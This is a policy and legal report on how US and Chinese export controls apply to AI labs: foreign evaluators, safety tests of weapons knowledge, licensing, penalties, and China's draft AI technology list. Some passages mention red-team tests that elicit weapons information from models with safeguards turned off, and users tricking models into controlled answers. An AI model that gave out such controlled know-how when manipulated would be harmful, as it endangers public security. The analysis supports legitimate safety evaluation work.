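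The exclusion in 4E001 for reporting a vulnerability helps if the laboratory tells a foreign software company about a flaw so that the company can fix it. It is less clear whether the exclusion helps a visiting evaluator who only wants to see how well the model finds flaws.

Evaluators also have to consider rules that depend on how their work will be used. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* reproduces section 744.6 of the EAR, which requires Americans to get a license before supporting the development of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* (2012) also requires a license to export anything subject to the EAR, including unlisted know-how, if the exporter knows that someone will use it for such weapons.

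On a very literal reading, a researcher who persuades a model to describe a weapon might be "supporting" its design. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test should not count as support, because it is meant to prevent weapons. Theirs is surely the better reading, since nobody in the test is developing a weapon. But BIS hasn't confirmed it, and the penalties for a violation include prison.

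### Questions, answers, grades and a score

A safety test produces several kinds of information, and export control law can treat them differently. Suppose a laboratory asks its model 100 questions about a military radar. An expert marks the answers, and the laboratory reports that the model got 62 right.

A question is harmless if it only asks for something, such as how to extend a radar's range. But test writers often add a lot of detail to make their questions realistic. If a question describes nine steps of an unpublished production process and asks for the tenth, it gives away most of the process before the model answers, whatever the file format. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset may itself be technical data if it contains the performance specifications of listed military systems.

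The model's raw answers are the most obvious risk and the hardest to predict. A laboratory can check its questions before a foreign colleague arrives, but it doesn't know what the model will answer. If the colleague watches the answers appear on screen, any release of controlled information happens before a lawyer can review them. It is safer for a cleared American team to run the test first and then decide what to share.

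The expert's grading can reveal more than the answers do. Suppose the model describes a process but makes two mistakes. The instructions won't work for a reader who can't spot the mistakes, unless the expert has corrected them. Even a tick with no corrections can help a foreign engineer. If the model proposes ten designs and the expert marks one as correct, the engineer doesn't have to test the other nine.

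The ITAR create another risk when an American expert discusses the grading with a foreign colleague. Helping a foreign person design or produce a military item can be a "defense service", which needs approval even if the American uses only public information. Telling the colleague that an answer deserves four points out of ten probably does not count as a defense service, but explaining how to repair the design in the answer might well count as one.

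A foreign reader can learn from the score itself how capable the model is, but not how to build a radar, so the score falls outside what BIS regulates as "technology". A score for each topic can usually be shared too, though a hostile state might learn from it which parts of a weapons project the model could help with. The main exception is nuclear weapons, because Restricted Data covers all data "concerning" their design, which could include an official judgment that a particular answer is right.

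A typical evaluation report has scores in the main text and sample answers in an appendix. A laboratory can often make the report safe to share by removing the appendix. A foreign reader then has to take the scores largely on trust, which is a serious drawback if she came to check the laboratory's claims.

### Is the information public, wrong or fundamental research?

The most common objection, which is often right, is that models' answers must be public because models learn mainly from public text. If the laboratory can find the whole answer in a textbook or on an open website, the EAR don't control it, and it helps for evaluators to record the source.

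Just Security gives three reasons why the objection sometimes fails. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no one has published. Some of the training data may not meet the legal tests for public information, and the ITAR's test is narrower than the EAR's. And answering one person's question does not publish the answer to everyone.

The argument about combining facts is the strongest but also the hardest to apply. Any good student puts public facts in a sensible order, and it would be odd to control every well-organized summary. But a model might solve an engineering problem that no public source has solved, and its answer would be new technology in any ordinary sense. Many answers will fall between these cases, and experts may reasonably disagree about them.

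The argument about publishing is weaker for a model that anyone can use. If every user who asks the same question gets the same answer, a laboratory could plausibly argue that the answer is already available to the public. That would be hard to argue for an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off, which evaluators often test.

If a model makes up a recipe that is completely wrong, the recipe shouldn't count as technology, because false information isn't "necessary" for producing anything. But the laboratory can't rely on this until someone competent has checked the answer, and that check is itself sensitive. A partly wrong answer may still contain a correct, controlled step. A design also doesn't have to work perfectly to be controlled, because the EAR's definition of "development" includes early design research and the testing of prototypes.

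Companies might also argue that their safety tests are fundamental research, which the EAR exclude if the researchers intend to publish the results. This exclusion covers the methods and scores that a company plans to publish, but not a model's dangerous answers, which a responsible company keeps secret because they are dangerous. The Law Reform Institute similarly published the overall finding of its own test but withheld the categories of equipment it had asked about.

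Finally, a company might argue that a model's outputs are protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give outputs some protection but does not rule out regulating them.

### Who is the exporter, and what have the agencies said?

A developer that runs its own model is probably the exporter. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the export. Just Security argues that the developer fits this definition because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards the model has. Civil liability under export law is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into giving the answer.

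In 2009, BIS told cloud companies that they are not the exporters when a customer abroad exports the results of a computation. An AI developer could fairly argue that a model's answer likewise belongs to the user who asked for it. The argument is weaker for a model than for cloud computing, because a model's answers can contain know-how the user never had. It is weaker still during a visit, because the developer has chosen the visitor, the model and often the questions.

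Other people can also be responsible. An American testing firm that passes a controlled answer to its own foreign employee makes a separate export. A foreign evaluator who deliberately extracts controlled know-how may break the rules herself, because BIS also requires authorization for any act that releases technology "to yourself or another person". Khawam and Schnabel's view that the foreign user can't be the exporter because she is the recipient may therefore be too simple.

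Developers would find it much easier to comply if software could screen the answers, but classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested whether language models could classify goods for export control and reported promising early results in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. Screening answers is harder because the software would also have to determine who is reading them and whether the information is already public.

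Khawam and Schnabel recommend that laboratories log their staff's prompts to internal models and the models' responses. A log can show what was released and to whom, though it can't undo the release. They also expect that laboratories may have to exclude employees who are Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, though not from using the models in general. This is because a laboratory can't know in advance whether a response will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, and the ITAR have a policy of denial for China.

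The agencies have said very little about this. Khawam and Schnabel found no authoritative guidance on model outputs from either the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the State Department. BIS has warned Americans that they may need a license for support that helps train AI models for companies headquartered in China. That warning could conceivably cover an American evaluator who tests a Chinese company's model and explains how to retrain it, but it does not mention safety tests.

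In September 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) invited comments on rules that hold back AI. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025) asked BIS and the State Department either to issue a general authorization covering exports for safety work on weapons risks or to confirm that companies need no authorization. The request suggests that OpenAI's own lawyers could not rule out a need for authorization, though the company has an obvious interest in lighter rules. In July 2026, after the order to Anthropic, Khawam and Schnabel were still calling on the government to publish a clear framework for foreign employees' access to models.

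## How does a lab get permission, and what happens if it does not?

A laboratory gets permission by applying to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license before it shares controlled technology. For military technical data under the ITAR, it applies to the State Department instead. BIS denies few applications outright, but the average review takes about two months. BIS also wrote its guidance for companies that hire foreigners rather than host them as guests. Sharing technology without a required license can lead to fines, a ban on exporting and, for willful violations, prison.

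### What the application contains

The organization releasing the technology applies for permission, not the person receiving it. Suppose an AI laboratory wants a Chinese chip researcher to read an unpublished processor design, and the design is under a national-security control that the exemption for AI chips doesn't remove. The laboratory fills in BIS's standard export form and attaches a letter of explanation and the researcher's résumé.

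The letter gives his passport number, visa details and home address, the building where he will see the design, and the design's ECCN. It also explains what he will learn and how he will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the technical description "the critical section" of the letter. The Bureau wants specifics, and warns that "for research purposes" is not an adequate statement of the end use.

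The résumé has to list his birthplace, any other citizenships, and every school and job, with an explanation for any gap. If he served in the military, it also has to give his rank and duties. BIS uses these details to judge whether he might pass the technology on. His birthplace can affect BIS's view of the risk, even though it doesn't determine which country the technology counts as being exported to.

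One application can cover several people, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), so a laboratory doesn't have to file separately for each member of a delegation.

### Who reviews it

BIS has nine days to do an initial review of the application, and may then refer it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS. If everyone agrees, the review should take about six weeks.

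If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a committee of assistant secretaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, although a few kinds of delay, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question, don't count toward the limit. Of the 37,943 applications of all kinds in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, only 614 went to the Operating Committee and 45 went higher.

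According to GAO, the State Department considers whether the technology could contribute to the spread of weapons, and the Energy Department considers nuclear uses. The Defense Department reviews the technology itself and can ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about people from certain countries. The FBI checks its records if Commerce asks.

BIS's stated policy is to approve a deemed-export license if three conditions are met:

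- its licensing policy would allow an export of the same technology to the person's home country
- there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized users or uses
- the applicant accepts the license conditions

For a Chinese citizen, BIS therefore applies its policy on exports to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) describes a presumption of denial for national-security items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military. A chip researcher from a civilian company might avoid that presumption, but one whose institute designs radar for the army probably would not.

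A license is even less likely for a researcher whose employer is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licenses for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. These were for unusual situations, such as closing a business in a sanctioned country. A technical visit by someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is hard to fit into that category.

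### What conditions come with a license

A standard license lasts two years and lets the laboratory share only the minimum technology the person needs for the role described in the application. Before sharing anything, the laboratory must give the person the license conditions in writing, and the person must sign a statement that they understand the conditions and won't pass the technology on without getting any authorization required. The laboratory must also record any change in the person's visa status or their departure from the company, and send BIS a copy of its procedures for limiting their access.

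BIS has a longer set of conditions for chip technology, but the version on its website is out of date. That version limits the researcher to the 65-nanometer generation of chips, which manufacturers introduced about twenty years ago. It also forbids access to "neutral network technology", presumably a misprint for neural networks. If BIS attached that condition to a license today, the laboratory could show the researcher very little of an AI processor.

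BIS can tailor a license's conditions to each case. Other departments have sometimes wanted more say in these conditions. In a later review, GAO recommended that Commerce consult them before changing the conditions, and Commerce agreed.

### How many applications succeed, and how long they take

Recent figures for Chinese nationals are scarce. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied three of 482 applications for licenses to release technology to them, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS has produced separate statistics on deemed exports for 2018 to 2022, but the main text of its 2025 report combines deemed export applications with all others, about 30,500 in total.

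A denial rate below 1 percent makes the process look easier than it is. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies seldom pay to prepare an application they expect BIS to reject. The same reasoning should apply to deemed exports, although CSET's figures leave them out. BIS can also return an application without deciding it. In fiscal year 2023 it returned 13 percent of all applications, denied 2 percent and approved 85 percent. The approval rate for China was lower, at about 70 percent in fiscal year 2022, according to China Economic Review's *70% approval rate for US-China export licenses in 2022*.

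The average review took 38 days in fiscal year 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, so most of the slowdown happened under the previous administration. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter blaming the current leadership of BIS and saying that the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. BIS says that a 43-day government shutdown also delayed reviews in late 2025.

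The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it leaves out those still pending. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a business group. Two-thirds had license applications pending for at least three months, and almost a third had some pending for one to two years. About a third complained of delays to deemed-export licenses, and some said the delays made it harder to recruit foreigners or staff research projects. The survey is small and the council wants looser controls, so the results are better evidence that long delays occur than of how common they are.

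Chinese cases tend to be slower still. In fiscal year 2022, they took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications. If the chip researcher is due in June, the laboratory should apply by the start of the year and have another plan for his visit in case BIS hasn't decided.

### Does the process suit a visit of a few days?

BIS designed its guidelines "for the employment situation" and warns that they may not fully apply to other situations. A laboratory can still seek a license for a short visit, but the standard application is written for a foreign person who will have a job, a place of work and a work visa.

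BIS can get a reasonable idea of what a new employee will need to know from her duties, but it is much harder to predict what a visitor will ask. The laboratory would have to decide months ahead which documents he will read and which subjects its engineers will discuss. If he asks about a controlled subject that the license doesn't cover, they can't answer without further permission. The license also applies only to the people it names, so it would not cover a last-minute replacement in the delegation.

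The argument for approving a visiting official is also weaker. BIS invites companies to explain an applicant's unusual skills and how the United States would benefit from keeping him as a permanent employee. A visiting official offers no such benefit and will soon go home, where he will probably write a report on what he has seen. The 2020 approvals are therefore weak evidence of how BIS would treat a delegation from a Chinese government institute.

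A laboratory will usually do better to plan a visit that needs no license. Under BIS's guidance on biological research, "just stepping foot into a facility" doesn't trigger a license requirement, even in a laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens. The same logic applies to an AI laboratory, as long as the visitor doesn't see or hear the controlled technology.

### What a technology control plan does

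A technology control plan is a company's written procedure for keeping controlled technology away from people who may not receive it. BIS asks license applicants to describe their plans. A laboratory that receives visitors without a license needs a plan just as much, because releasing any technology that requires a license to those visitors would be a violation.

BIS's guidelines don't prescribe a format. GAO reports that Commerce's inspectors wanted someone to review every possible point of access to the technology. For an AI laboratory, that means starting with an inventory, because staff need one to know what they are supposed to hide. Someone has to classify the chip designs, attack tools, encryption code and weapons-test results, and record where each is stored and who can open it.

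A sensible plan would then keep visitors on a fixed route away from the chip team's desks, and have someone wipe the whiteboards and lock the screens along it beforehand. Guests would wear distinctive badges and use a separate wireless network that can't reach internal files. Their escort should know enough about the technology to notice when an engineer's answer strays into a controlled subject, which a receptionist can't do.

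Conversation is the hardest part of a visit to control. Engineers like explaining their work to people who understand it, and a lunch with visiting experts can easily move from a published paper to the unpublished chip the team is building next. The laboratory can tell its staff what they may discuss and ask them to refer anything else to the escort. It should also record who attended, what they saw and what they asked, in case BIS later wants to know.

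Foreign employees need different precautions because they are in the building every day and have accounts on the lab's systems. The plan has to restrict their access to code repositories, shared documents, chat channels and meeting recordings. The chip industry already does much of this. In its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), BIS described companies that limit access to proprietary technology, vet employees and have them sign nondisclosure agreements.

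### Penalties and cases

A criminal violation of the EAR can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) gives the maximum civil penalty as $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure is adjusted for inflation, so it may be higher now. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which might hurt an AI company with data centers abroad more than the fine would.

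The rule about twice the value is easier to apply to shipments of goods than to conversations. BIS tells applicants to value a deemed export at a nominal one dollar per person, though it might value the technology much higher in a penalty case.

The case of Suntek Microwave, a small California electronics company, most closely resembles a laboratory visit. Prosecutors alleged that Suntek and its president, Charlie Kuan, let three Chinese visitors into the plant to learn controlled technology and take it back to China. BIS also accused the company of training Chinese employees in controlled manufacturing methods without licenses. Suntek had also shipped amplifiers with military uses to China under false paperwork.

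Kuan and Suntek pleaded guilty to criminal charges. FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule* reports that Suntek's criminal fine was more than $339,000. In the civil settlement of May 2004, Suntek agreed to pay $275,000 and Kuan $187,000, and both lost their export privileges for 20 years. BIS suspended the civil payments because Kuan was unemployed and the company had closed.

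New Focus, another California company, received a lighter penalty. While investigating some unlicensed shipments of amplifiers, it discovered that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee had seen controlled manufacturing technology. It reported this to BIS and cooperated, which substantially reduced the penalty. The company paid $200,000 to settle the whole case, including the shipments.

The best-known prison sentence came under the arms rules. J. Reece Roth, a retired plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data and carried some of it on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

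In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld Roth's conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items. The university's export-control officer had warned him, so it was hard for him to claim ignorance. An AI researcher who ignores a similar warning from the company's lawyers would have much the same difficulty.

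Cases like these are rare, and the fines are usually modest. GAO found that from fiscal year 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for deemed exports, and the largest single fine was $560,000. Companies have paid much larger penalties for shipping goods and software, or for giving technical help with rockets, as the satellite makers Loral and Hughes did. In 2025, BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties of all kinds, including $95 million from Cadence Design Systems for sending chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organizations.

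### Does the rule work?

Reviewers have criticized the rule for opposite reasons. Some think that it covers too much, and others that BIS hardly enforces it.

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) took the first view. The Commerce secretary set up the committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The report opens with a remark by the former national security advisor McGeorge Bundy that people who guard their toothbrushes as zealously as their diamonds will probably lose more diamonds.

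beSpacific's *Final Report of the Deemed Export Advisory Committee* quotes the committee's conclusion that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose". The committee argued that information and scientists now moved around the world too freely for the old approach, and that other countries' economies had grown. According to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*, the committee wanted a simpler system with "higher fences" around a few technologies.

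Business groups had long complained about the rule, but twelve of them doubted that the committee's plan was practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that its rules had to protect American innovation as well as sensitive technology, but it never replaced the system.

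GAO had the opposite worry. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million visas for skilled workers from 13 countries of concern in fields such as computing and engineering. Over the same period, BIS licensed the release of technology to only about 3,200 people from those countries. Commerce had also nearly stopped checking visa applications for possible deemed exports, screening 54,000 in fiscal year 2001 and 150 in fiscal year 2009.

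The large gap between the number of visas and the number of licenses doesn't show how many companies broke the rule, because most programmers never see controlled technology. GAO acknowledged that not every worker with such a visa needs a license, and recommended that Commerce find out how many needed one.

GAO's evidence on monitoring is stronger. Almost every deemed-export license had security conditions, but Commerce had no program to check whether companies followed them. It started one in 2006 and dropped it after fiscal year 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. Commerce's advice could also be unreliable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) applied for 37 licenses on Commerce's guidance, and Commerce processed them for 17 months before telling NIH that it no longer needed to apply.

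The Commerce Department's inspector general found a similar problem with AI chips. In 2022, BIS exempted deemed exports from its new chip controls after consulting the National Security Council and the Defense, State and Energy departments. The agencies thought American companies gained more from foreign talent than the country risked from Chinese employees who might take technology home. BIS also expected companies to protect their own secrets, since a leak could ruin a company.

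The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General didn't dispute that judgment, but it objected that BIS, according to a senior official, had no program to assess whether companies' internal controls worked. The office thought that companies nobody checks may become less careful. BIS asked for public comments on the exemption, and most supported it, but BIS didn't ask whether to add safeguards. In August 2024, BIS agreed to take further steps and planned more outreach to the companies.

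The security case for the rule is that some foreign governments collect technology through their citizens working, studying or visiting in the United States, as the U.S. counterintelligence chief told Congress in 2005. A company can check a guest's publications and employer, but it can't search the files of the Defense Intelligence Agency. A license application gives the government a chance to search them before the guest learns about the technology.

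In the same testimony, the counterintelligence chief said that people who are not known intelligence officers do much of the collecting, and that the government often has little idea who they are. Checking their résumés and records wouldn't reveal them. Licensing is therefore likely to work better against people with known ties to a foreign military than against a respected scientist whose government asks for his help after he returns home.

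### Foreign staff at AI laboratories

BIS's rules on AI chips and model weights mostly spared companies' foreign employees, but the June 2026 letter initially barred Anthropic's. Just Security cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that administration officials had raised the idea of barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether before the letter was sent. After companies objected, the government left the idea out of the president's June executive order on AI.

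A ban based on citizenship would reduce the risk that an employee copies the weights of an unreleased model. That could do far more damage than showing a visitor a demonstration, and the deemed-export rule currently does little to stop it, since closed weights usually need no license. But a ban would also exclude people who never work with the weights, would not stop an American from selling secrets, and could drive researchers to foreign competitors. When BIS asked about ending the chip exemption, companies and others warned that they would lose experienced employees and have to disrupt long-term projects. They had an interest in saying so, but the agencies that approved the exemption had reached much the same conclusion.

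In Just Security, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel call for a framework that would vet people according to risk, so that companies can keep recruiting abroad. They see the greatest risk in jobs that involve unreleased models, weights, source code or weapons tests. Under such a framework, an engineer who works on the billing system would presumably need far less vetting than one who handles the weights.

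The government already has a basis for helping. In a memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Intelligence agencies could spot connections that a company's own background check would miss.

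Even if a lab has vetted a Chinese employee, it still needs a license to let a model give him controlled know-how. For vetting to be enough, BIS would have to write an exemption for vetted staff, similar to the one it has for some companies' foreign offices. The State Department would have to do the same for military data, which is unlikely given its policy of denial for China.

Even a broad exemption for employees would probably leave out visitors. A company can vet a new researcher for months and then supervise her for years. It would be much harder to persuade American intelligence agencies to vouch for a Chinese government scientist who is visiting for a few days.

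## What does Chinese law stop Chinese labs from showing foreigners?

Chinese law already restricts exports of some AI-related technology, such as tools for finding security holes and algorithms for recommending content. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding the core technology of the largest AI models, but it had not published a final list by early December. China also has its own deemed-export rule, but it is in a different law from the list of AI technologies, so it is often unclear what a Chinese laboratory may show a foreign guest in Beijing.

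### Two separate systems

The National People's Congress's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, other goods, technologies and services that matter to national security, and technical data about all of these. Article 2 applies to moving a controlled item out of China and to "the provision of controlled items" by a Chinese citizen or organization to a foreigner or foreign organization. In the second case, the article does not require the item to cross a border.

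The law firm Pillsbury (2020) compares the second act to a deemed export and warns that it could affect what Chinese and foreign employees of the same company tell each other. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, a guide from the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service, states that the rule applies anywhere in the world. A Chinese citizen in Paris might therefore need a license from Beijing to give a French colleague a controlled design.

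Article 2 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which implements the law for dual-use items, covers transfers through "donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance, and other means". Joint testing could well count as cooperation. A demonstration might count as an exhibition, although the regulation's later provisions on exhibitions are about shipping items to and from shows. Article 2 doesn't specify how much a foreigner has to learn before a demonstration counts, whereas under the US rule an inspection has to reveal technology.

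In the other, older system, the ministries of commerce and of science publish a catalogue of technologies under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a license. Companies can export other technology freely but have to register the contract, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

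Under this system, a technology export is a transfer from inside China to outside through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, according to a ministry spokesperson in a Hong Kong news report, *商務部：限制出口電池正極材料製備等技術* (陳, 2025). The definition depends on where the technology goes, not on who hears about it. "Outside" means outside mainland China, so sending technology to Hong Kong counts as an export.

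Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue is not part of the dual-use system. Adding an AI technology to the catalogue therefore doesn't by itself bring that technology under the 2020 law's rule on foreigners.

| | US deemed-export rule | China's Export Control Law | China's technology catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an export | Releasing an item to a foreign person in the United States | Sending an item abroad, or providing it to a foreigner anywhere | Transferring technology out of mainland China |
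| What it covers | Technology and source code | Goods, technologies, services and related data | Listed technologies |
| Does the foreigner's country matter? | Yes | Not under Article 2 | No |
| Are permanent residents exempt? | Yes | Article 2 has no exemption | The definition doesn't mention nationality |

Chinese officials can also control unlisted items. Under Article 12 of the 2020 law, an exporter needs a license for one if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the item may endanger "national security or interest". A notice from the authorities resembles an American is-informed letter, but the grounds are much broader than the military-intelligence risk that the US Commerce Department cited against Anthropic. The law covers providing items to foreigners inside China, so a notice could stop a demonstration in Beijing.

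The ministry can also temporarily control unlisted items for two years and renew the controls twice, for a total of six years. It can similarly restrict technologies outside the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide for Chinese manufacturers.

A laboratory that needs a dual-use license should get an answer within 45 working days. The ministry doesn't count time spent on expert advice or site inspections, and the limit doesn't apply to cases that need the State Council's approval.

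### AI technology already in the catalogue

MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the version now in force, mentions AI by name in only a few places, mostly to do with language.

The best-known AI entries date from 2020, when the ministries restricted technology for "personalized information push", or software that learns a user's preferences and chooses content to match. They did so after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministries also restricted AI interfaces designed for Chinese and for minority languages, a restriction that might cover parts of a Chinese chatbot.

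The restrictions on cyber technology matter more for a safety test. Since 2020 the catalogue has restricted the export of methods for discovering vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code. A Chinese laboratory that sends a foreign partner its unpublished tools for testing a model's hacking skills may already need a license. The catalogue prohibits the export of information-security technology that involves state secrets.

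One older entry may be broader than the ministries intended. It restricts networking and parallel-processing technology for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second. That was very fast when the ministries first listed the subject in 2008, but a few modern AI processors together exceed it. Read literally, the entry could cover methods for linking the processors in almost any large AI cluster, if the cluster counts as a supercomputer.

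### The October 2026 draft

Chinese regulators were discussing tighter controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). On October 16 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17.

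| Subject | Would be prohibited | Would be restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of leading models |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defense, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
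| Cybersecurity | AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking sensitive systems | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Some chip designs; methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors |
| Media and language | Some systems for verifying whether content is genuine | Some deepfake detection, voice identification and translation |

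The "core technology" of a model includes its weights, source code and architecture. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter article, it also includes key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The entry would apply to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
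- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The first number is the same as in the US Diffusion Rule. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by October 20, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four Chinese models passed the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token, so a very large model can take relatively little computation to train. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula multiplies 6 by the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth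 of the first threshold, but the model meets the second.

The third test is the vaguest. It is based on overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, but does not specify a ranking body. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often differ, and that a model might be covered because it ranks in the top ten on one narrow measure.

The two entries on training data would apply even if the data never left China. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The restricted entry would not cover a model if the important data it was trained on was lawfully public. It also would not cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer met several other conditions, such as ensuring that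 the model doesn't reproduce the data. Neither exception would remove the controls on a leading model's core technology.

The draft is stricter than US law about some routine engineering discussions. It would restrict some methods for scheduling communication and recovering from faults in clusters of more than 10,000 processors. US law usually lets an engineer in California tell a Chinese visitor how she runs such a cluster.

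### Online use and open weights

ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces answers in which the Commerce Ministry said that letting people abroad use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface would not be an export of the model's technology, a question American law has left open. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device would also be outside the controls. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would be an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get automatic approval.

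Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that an online customer gets the model's answers but not the model itself. If the company also sends the customer controlled technical documents, it has to consider those separately. The ministry's answer mentions only restricted models, so it does not clearly cover the prohibited models trained on core data.

The AI controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A lab would still need a license to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but the ministry plans to approve such releases automatically, almost as soon as the company reports them. Prohibited technologies would not qualify for automatic approval. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to rush to release their next models before the list becomes final.

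### What applies now

The ministries asked for comments by November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), from December 3, still describes the list as a proposal.

However, the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even for exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can specify other situations later.

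Companies have to identify the recipient, the technology, its intended use and its secrecy grade on the form. They also have to describe exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. Registration is not a license, and it hasn't stopped exports so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

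### A foreign evaluator in Beijing

Suppose the draft list is in force and a Beijing lab invites a British evaluator to spend a week testing an unreleased model with 2.5 trillion parameters.

She could probably question the model at a terminal, which is much like the online use that the ministry excluded, though she would be in the building. She could probably also run her own tests on weights that stay on the laboratory's servers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest looking at what technology and rights of use the foreign party actually obtains, and she would obtain results but no copy of the weights. The ministry hasn't confirmed that reading.

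If the British evaluator took home a copy of the weights, the laboratory would need a license. The hardest case is a conversation about unpublished training methods, which the draft treats as core technology in their own right. Under the catalogue's definition, no export happens while the knowledge stays in Beijing, so the laboratory could more safely explain the methods to a foreigner who lives there. But the evaluator will fly home with her notes in a few days, and officials could reasonably call that a transfer through technical cooperation.

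The 2020 law could apply sooner. If the methods were on the dual-use list, or the ministry had notified the lab that they were sensitive, even providing them to her in Beijing would need a license. A cautious host would ask the ministry beforehand, and the law requires officials to respond to questions about whether an item is controlled.

The ministry has promised automatic approval for joint research that uses resources abroad and for work on international standards, and extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China supports. It has not mentioned safety evaluations. Her host could try to present the test as joint research to qualify, but a test run entirely on servers in Beijing would use few, if any, resources abroad.

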